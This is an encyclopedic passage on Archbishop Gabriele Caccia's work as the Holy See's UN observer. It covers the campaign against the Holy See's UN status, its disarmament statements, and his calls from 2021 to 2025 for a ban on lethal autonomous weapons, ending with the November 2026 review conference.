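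The Holy See has a separate mission at the UN's offices in Geneva. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero has been its Permanent Observer since 2023. The Human Rights Council, the World Health Organization and the UN refugee agency are based in Geneva, and diplomats also hold expert talks there on autonomous weapons under an existing weapons treaty. The two observers report to the same department in Rome and defend the same positions, but Caccia did not run the Geneva mission, so its interventions should not be attributed to him.

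### The "See Change" campaign

In 1999 Catholics for a Free Choice, an American abortion-rights group now called Catholics for Choice, began a campaign against the Holy See's status at the UN. More than 70 organisations joined within three days, according to Catholics for Choice's *International Campaign Calls into Question Vatican's Seat at UN*. They asked Secretary-General Kofi Annan for an official review and planned to send him postcards from around the world. Sandrasagra (2000) reported in *Over 450 Women and Human Rights Groups Challenge Vatican's Special Status* that the coalition had more than 450 members by March 2000. Frances Kissling, president of Catholics for a Free Choice, told the press that it was "simply unfair" to treat one religion as a state when every other took part as a non-governmental organisation.

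The Catholics for Choice booklet *The “See Change” Campaign* (2013) calls the Holy See's presence at the UN "an accident of history". This is partly true. Vatican City joined the international postal and telecommunications unions soon after 1929 for practical reasons, since it had a post office and a radio station. Both unions later became UN specialised agencies, which made it easier for the Holy See to claim a place at UN meetings.

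The quarrel was mostly about abortion. In its online summary, *The “See Change” Campaign*, Catholics for Choice accuses the Church's representatives of using their access to impose "an ultraconservative agenda". C-Fam, an anti-abortion lobby group that works at the UN and opposed the campaign, attributes it to the Holy See's resistance to abortion at UN conferences. C-Fam's *Campaign Defending Catholic Church at UN Grows to More than 4,000* counted more than 4,000 organisations on the Holy See's side and about 500 against. Each side gathered its own names, so the totals show how well each could mobilise its supporters.

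The Holy See's legal reply to its critics is that it is distinct from Vatican City. The Holy See Mission argues that the Holy See can conclude treaties as the legal equal of a state, and that popes sent and received envoys long before they ruled any territory. On this view, Vatican City's small size is irrelevant because the Holy See holds the seat. Governments' conduct supports the argument. Most of them keep diplomatic relations with the Holy See, and the preamble to resolution 58/314 lists many treaties to which states have admitted it.

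This is a good answer to the claim that the Holy See has no legal capacity to be there, but a weaker one to Kissling's complaint about fairness. No law obliges the UN to treat every body that can sign treaties as an observer state. The Sovereign Military Order of Malta, a Catholic order that also exchanges ambassadors, has been an Assembly observer since 1994 without being classed as a state. A similar arrangement would let the Holy See keep a voice in the Assembly, but it might lose its vote at "all States" conferences, the part of its status that critics have most reason to dislike.

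The member states have shown no interest in such a change. Five years after the campaign began, they adopted resolution 58/314 without a vote, confirming the Holy See as an observer state and widening its rights. That settled the matter politically for the time being, and Catholics for Choice now lists "See Change" among its past campaigns. The objection remains open, though, because the Assembly granted those rights by resolution and could change them with another.

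### The seventh observer

Caccia was the seventh Permanent Observer in New York. Monsignor Alberto Giovannetti opened the mission in 1964, and Giovanni Cheli, Renato Martino, Celestino Migliore, Francis Chullikatt and Bernardito Auza followed him. Martino stayed for sixteen years. Cheli and Martino later became cardinals.

When Pope Francis appointed him in November 2019, Caccia said he hoped to bring "the light of Catholic social teaching" to the UN's debates. He looked forward to the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020 and wanted to help the organisation renew its commitment to preventing war, defending human dignity and rights, promoting development and upholding international law. The mission had used almost the same four headings in 2018 to describe what the UN Charter and Catholic teaching have in common. His statement offered no new policy, which is usual for a diplomat taking over an existing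 programme. He began work on 16 January 2020. Within two months the pandemic had emptied the UN building, and most of the anniversary events were held online.

Nuclear disarmament was one of the mission's regular subjects. In October 2022, eight months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Caccia's delegation addressed the First Committee. In the speech, published as the Holy See Mission's *Statement of the Holy See at the General Debate*, the delegation began with the Cuban missile crisis of sixty years before and said that any threat to use nuclear weapons deserves "unequivocal and unhesitating condemnation". Most listeners probably took this to refer to Russia's recent threats, but the delegation named no country, which was consistent with the neutrality that the Holy See gives as its reason for staying an observer.

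The delegation also asked the remaining states to sign and ratify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which cannot take effect without their ratification, and recalled that governments have carried out more than two thousand nuclear tests. It regretted that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had failed to agree on a final document that summer, and welcomed nine new ratifications of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. It argued that the states joining that ban were recognising that nuclear deterrence is "not only illegal but also immoral".

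The Holy See is free to make its own moral judgement, but the legal claim is more doubtful. The ban treaty forbids its parties to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, but it does not bind other states, and no nuclear-armed state has joined. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake.

In the same speech, the delegation condemned the growing use of anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, the weapons that most often kill civilians after the fighting has moved on, and called on all states to join the conventions that ban them. It said world military spending, which had just passed two trillion dollars a year, was a waste of resources that could save lives. It also asked for a ban on anti-satellite missile tests.

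Such a speech puts the Holy See's position on the record, but it is hard to show that it changed any government's policy. Many states and campaign groups were making the same requests, and the Holy See could neither submit nor vote on a resolution on nuclear weapons.

After Caccia moved to Washington in March 2026, the New York post stayed vacant for twenty weeks. A mission's next most senior diplomat normally runs it during such a gap. The vacancy came at an awkward time for the mission's disarmament work, because the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had scheduled their next review conference in New York for April and May.

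On 25 July the Holy See Press Office announced the appointment of Archbishop Christophe-Zakhia El-Kassis as permanent observer. Born in Beirut in 1968, he is a Maronite priest with doctorates in civil and canon law, according to The Catholic Register's *Apostolic nuncio to UAE and Yemen named Holy See's new permanent observer* (2026). He had been nuncio to Pakistan and then to the United Arab Emirates and Yemen. Before that he had worked in the Section for Relations with States, whereas Caccia had worked in General Affairs during his years in Rome.

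## Caccia's UN statements on artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. UN documents call the lethal ones lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Between 2021 and 2025 Caccia spoke about them repeatedly in New York, usually in a paragraph or two of a longer speech on disarmament. From October 2023 his main demand was a treaty by 2026 that would ban them. As of late 2026, governments have not agreed to start negotiating one.

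The mission often publishes speeches without naming the speaker. Mission newsletters, UN copies of the texts and press reports identify Caccia as the speaker for most of the speeches below. The rest are attributed to "the Holy See's delegation", so Caccia may or may not have delivered them himself.

### From one sentence to a moratorium, 2021–2022

Pope Francis raised the subject in his video address to the General Assembly in September 2020. Caccia's own early references were brief. His speech to the First Committee's general debate on 11 October 2021, *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (2021), covered nuclear weapons, landmines and small arms but did not mention AI. He spoke again two days later, according to Exaudi's *Holy See Repeats Call to End 'Dirty Bombs'* (2021). In the text of that speech, the Holy See Mission's *First Committee Debate* (2021), he gave one sentence to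 autonomous weapons, saying that they and armed drones made it urgent to address "the ethical necessity to preserve human responsibility".

Just before that sentence, he had praised the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. He cited its protocol on blinding lasers as a sign that the treaty could grow, but he did not ask for a new protocol on autonomous weapons.

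In Geneva, a group of government experts discusses these weapons under the Convention. Zengarini (2021) reported in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* that in December 2021 the Holy See was already complaining of the group's minimal progress and calling for a legally binding instrument.

In October 2022 the delegation in New York made a similar demand in the First Committee speech that condemned any threat to use nuclear weapons. It urged states to consider a moratorium on developing and using autonomous weapons while they negotiated a treaty. According to the Holy See Mission's text, the treaty would ban systems that target human beings and require all weapons to stay under "meaningful, human control". That phrase has no agreed legal definition, but it roughly means that people keep real control over decisions to use force. The proposal was more detailed than any Caccia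 made in the following years.

### "By 2026"

The proposal to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 came from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, in a July 2023 policy brief called *A New Agenda for Peace*. That September, Archbishop Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, asked the General Assembly for a pause on such weapons while states negotiated, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023).

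On 11 October 2023, in the First Committee's general debate, Caccia adopted Guterres's date. He argued that deadly weapons must stay in human hands because only humans have an "individual conscience" and so only they can keep the use of weapons within international humanitarian law, the law of war. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the General Debate of the First Committee* (2023) calls giving machines the capacity to kill autonomously "not only legally questionable, but also morally abhorrent".

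On 24 October he returned to the subject in the committee's debate on conventional weapons. He repeated the 2026 date and asked all states to refrain from developing the weapons in the meantime. According to the Holy See Mission's *Statement at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2023), he said they can "never be morally responsible subjects" and that they violate "the dictates of public conscience". (The mission's newsletter, *Pope Francis Declares October 27 as a Day of Prayer* (2023), names Caccia as the speaker on both days.)

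"Public conscience" is a legal term as well as a moral one. It comes from the Martens clause, which has appeared in treaties on the law of war since 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience even where no treaty covers their case. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful.

Caccia did not quote the second half of Guterres's recommendation, that states should also regulate all other autonomous weapons. Few governments defend a weapon with no human control at all. The harder cases are weapons that pick their own targets within a certain area and time after a soldier launches them. A ban limited to weapons that "function without human control or oversight" might not cover these, depending on what counts as oversight.

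### Nuclear governance as a model, 2024

On 1 April 2024 Caccia addressed the Disarmament Commission, a UN body that makes recommendations but does not negotiate treaties. He spoke about AI as a whole, proposing that states consider an international agency for it and adopt a binding treaty on its development and use.

Caccia's model for governing AI was the control of nuclear technology. In the Holy See Mission's *Statement at the United Nations Disarmament Commission* (2024), he credited the nuclear non-proliferation system with allowing the peaceful use of nuclear energy while limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He noted that governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency before they adopted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency came eleven years earlier. By that precedent, governments could found an AI agency before adopting an AI treaty.

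Caccia drew a parallel between AI and nuclear technology, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Zengarini (2024), in the Vatican News report *Holy See*, instead wrote that Caccia wanted an AI treaty modelled on the 2017 nuclear ban, which he praised in the same speech. The two models would lead to very different treaties, because the 2017 treaty forbids nuclear weapons outright, while the older system promotes nuclear technology and tries to keep it away from military use.

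The parallel has limits, because nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal stores of it, while a trained AI model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. Large data centres and their chips are easier to count, so an agency could perhaps begin there, but Caccia did not discuss whether his agency would inspect anything, or what. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and the Holy See has complained for years that they are slow to give them up.

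Two days later, the delegation spoke in the Commission's working group on emerging technologies. It quoted Pope Francis's warning that remote-control systems have made people less aware of the destruction they cause and of their responsibility for it. The Holy See Mission's *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024) also rejects the "technocratic paradigm", Francis's name for the belief that all technical progress is good in itself.

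That October the delegation repeated the argument about conscience and the 2026 date in the First Committee's general debate, but in milder words. It said the prospect of machines free to kill raised "serious legal and moral concerns", according to the Holy See Mission, whereas a year earlier it had called the prospect abhorrent. The delegation also asked that humans alone control lethal autonomous weapons, an odd request because a weapon under full human control is not autonomous. Caccia was clearer on 24 October, when he asked again for a ban by 2026 and for restraint until then, as Independent Catholic News' *Holy See decries record-high military expenditure* reported.

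### Risks in war and in hospitals, 2025

Caccia returned to the Disarmament Commission in April 2025. He said that the growing use of AI in weapons "could pose further existential risks", and he encouraged states to create a legal framework for emerging technologies. In *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Gabriele Caccia* (2025), "further" means beyond the risk of nuclear war, which he had just discussed. He was talking about what armed states might do with AI, and did not address the separate worry, common among AI researchers, that a very capable system might escape its makers' control.

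Caccia's two speeches in early May were about civilian AI. Francis had died on 21 April and the cardinals had not yet elected Leo XIV, so he relied on documents the Holy See had already issued.

On 6 May he addressed a special meeting of the Economic and Social Council on AI. He said international regulation should rest on common ethical principles and offered the Rome Call for AI Ethics as an example. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body, issued the Call in 2020, and companies and governments have signed it. The Holy See Mission (2025) lists its principles as transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability and privacy. Signing is voluntary and does not oblige anyone to follow them.

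The next day, at the UN's forum on science, technology and innovation, Caccia made a more concrete argument in his most developed statement on AI outside war. He said AI could give many more people access to knowledge, but using it as the standard answer to every problem could discourage solidarity and debate and leave people isolated. He warned that if basic services come to depend on AI, the rich will get advanced, personalised tools while others still struggle to get any service. In health care, for example, AI could reinforce a "medicine for the rich". The danger is real, but AI could also narrow the gap, since a cheap AI tool may be the only specialist advice a poor patient can get.

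On 22 May, he raised the weapons ban at a Security Council open debate on protecting civilians, though the mission's newsletter for that month dates the speech to 23 May (Holy See Mission, 2025). He told the Council that meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions is a moral responsibility as well as a matter of legal accountability. The Holy See Mission's text again gives 2026 as the date for a treaty.

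In the First Committee's general debate on 17 October 2025, Caccia described a new arms race in which states were building AI into military systems of "enormous destructive potential". He said autonomous weapons cross every legal, security and humanitarian boundary, and above all the ethical one.

A week later he compared autonomous weapons with anti-personnel landmines, which several European states had just decided to return to their arsenals. Anyone can set off a mine by accident, and he said the "same concern" applied to all weapons without meaningful human control. "Decisions over life and death must not be surrendered to machines", he told the committee, according to the Holy See Mission. He asked states not to develop or use the weapons. The mission's newsletter confirms that he gave both speeches.

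### The argument from conscience

Put together, Caccia's case against autonomous weapons has four steps:

1. Only a person has a conscience and can be morally responsible for an act.
2. The law of war calls for judgement. An attacker must tell civilians from fighters and decide whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage.
3. This judgement is partly moral, so a machine cannot make it.
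4. A machine must therefore not decide to kill, and states should ban weapons that do so.

Caccia tended to state the first and last steps of the argument without the steps between them. The delegation came closest to stating those in 2022, when it said that autonomous weapons separate moral judgement from the act of harming and so cannot comply with the law.

His opponents attack the third step. The law of war binds states and people, and it has never required a weapon, such as an artillery shell, to have a conscience. In their view, the commander who launches an autonomous weapon makes the moral judgement beforehand, and a court can punish him if he launches it recklessly. This reply works well for a weapon that searches for warships over an empty stretch of sea in the ten minutes after launch, but badly for one that searches a town for days, because the commander cannot know whom it will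 meet.

In 2024 Guterres published governments' views on autonomous weapons in report A/79/88. Russia told him that existing law is sufficient and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. The Holy See's claim that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law of war partly supports Russia's position, because if the claim is true, using them is already illegal. A treaty would still be useful because it could define human control, and could stop states from building the weapons before anyone had to argue in court about a particular attack. Caccia's demand for restraint in development rests on the second reason. In October 2025 he wanted a treaty in place before the weapons spread.

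Some governments also argued in their replies that autonomy could make attacks more accurate. The United States had made this case at length in a 2018 paper for the Geneva experts. Better sensors and software might identify military targets more reliably than a tired soldier, and a machine does not panic or take revenge. Whether autonomy improves accuracy in practice depends on the weapon and where it is used, and armies publish little information that outsiders could check.

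Suppose, though, that the Americans are right, and some autonomous weapon kills fewer civilians than soldiers would in the same battle. The claim that machines cannot apply the law would then look weak, but the claim that a machine should never decide to kill a person would be unaffected, because it does not depend on the number of deaths. Anyone who holds that second claim must then accept that more civilians will die to keep the decision human. Caccia did not address this in any of these speeches, though it is the hardest question for his position and will become harder if the technology improves.

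States banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm they do to civilians, and did not need a theory of conscience to do so. A treaty on autonomous weapons could be justified on the same practical grounds as long as the weapons remain unreliable, but if they became reliable, only the moral argument for a treaty would remain.

### Where the argument came from

Caccia was presenting existing Holy See positions. The proposal for an AI agency goes back to "Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems", a working paper that the Holy See submitted in Geneva in December 2021. Caccia's 2024 speech cites paragraph 24 of the paper, and Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban* (2024) gives its title in a footnote.

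From 2024 Caccia's mission relied mainly on Pope Francis's message for the World Day of Peace of 1 January 2024, which was about AI. Some of the message's wording had appeared in earlier Holy See statements. National Catholic Register's *Vatican Again Calls for a Moratorium on Killer Robots* reports that in 2021 the Holy See's envoy in Geneva called the human capacity for moral judgement "more than a complex collection of algorithms", and Francis's message contains the same words. In September 2023 Gallagher demanded "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems". The same phrase is in Francis's message, which he signed that December, and the delegation in New York quoted it as the pope's the following April.

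The wording passed from the diplomats to the pope and back. The Secretariat of State both directs the diplomats and prepares papal texts, which helps explain the exchange. Merlo (2024) reported in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons* that Balestrero made the same case to the Geneva experts in March 2024, insisting that humans stay in control of decisions.

The third source is *Antiqua et Nova*, a long note on AI that two Vatican departments published in January 2025. Caccia cited it three times in his speech of 7 May, including for the phrase "medicine for the rich". The note also discusses autonomous weapons and mentions that some AI researchers fear an "existential risk". Caccia used that term in his April speech and may have taken it from the note, although he cited the peace message for that part of the speech.

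### After New York

Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical on industrial labour, *Rerum Novarum*, and presented it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

On 3 June, Caccia, by then nuncio in Washington, spoke at the AI Honors gala, a black-tie dinner attended by more than 400 officials, executives and academics. Decode39's *The Algorithm and Humanism* reported that he compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and said that no single field could guide the technology's future, which needed "science and policy, business and public service, ethics and faith". He also said that human dignity should guide its development "from the beginning, at every stage". Letters from Leo's *Pope Leo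 XIV's New AI Encyclical Is Already Making a Dent* also printed part of the speech. Neither outlet quotes him on autonomous weapons, a subject on which the Holy See and the American government disagree.

The mission in New York drew on the encyclical on 19 June, at the General Assembly's first meeting with the co-chairs of the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. The delegation welcomed the panel's task of assessing AI's risks and effects from evidence. It also quoted Leo's view that people must examine how a system was designed and what idea of the human person its data and models contain, as well as whether it is used for good or bad purposes. The delegation added that "technology is never neutral". This attention to design was a change of emphasis from Caccia's speeches, which had mostly been about how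 people use AI.

The panel is much weaker than the agency Caccia proposed in 2024. It can report on AI but cannot inspect or regulate it.

### What became of the 2026 target

The General Assembly has supported action on autonomous weapons by large majorities every year since 2023. In the First Committee, 164 states voted for the resolution in 2023, 161 in 2024 and 156 in 2025. In 2026, 163 did, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a page from Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group for a ban. The resolutions keep the subject on the Assembly's agenda but are not binding, and voting for one does not commit a state to joining a treaty.

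The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva was responsible for the decisions that mattered for the target. The Holy See is a full party to the convention and takes part through its Geneva mission. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). This was a real advance because governments had argued about the definition for years.

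The Convention's Review Conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations on a set of rules. By midweek, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The Convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so any party could have blocked the proposal.

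The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and diplomats spent the last night negotiating over a handful of words. The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

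Guterres had recommended concluding a treaty by 2026, and Caccia repeated that recommendation for two years. The conference therefore missed the target by a wide margin, and would have missed it even if the seven countries had got their way. The same report mistakenly describes 2026 as Guterres's deadline for launching negotiations.

Some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the Convention. Governments negotiated the 1997 landmine treaty and the 2008 cluster munitions treaty this way, and the General Assembly convened the conference that negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No single state could block a text in such a process, but Russia, the United States and Israel could still refuse to sign it, as the nuclear-armed states have done with the nuclear ban.
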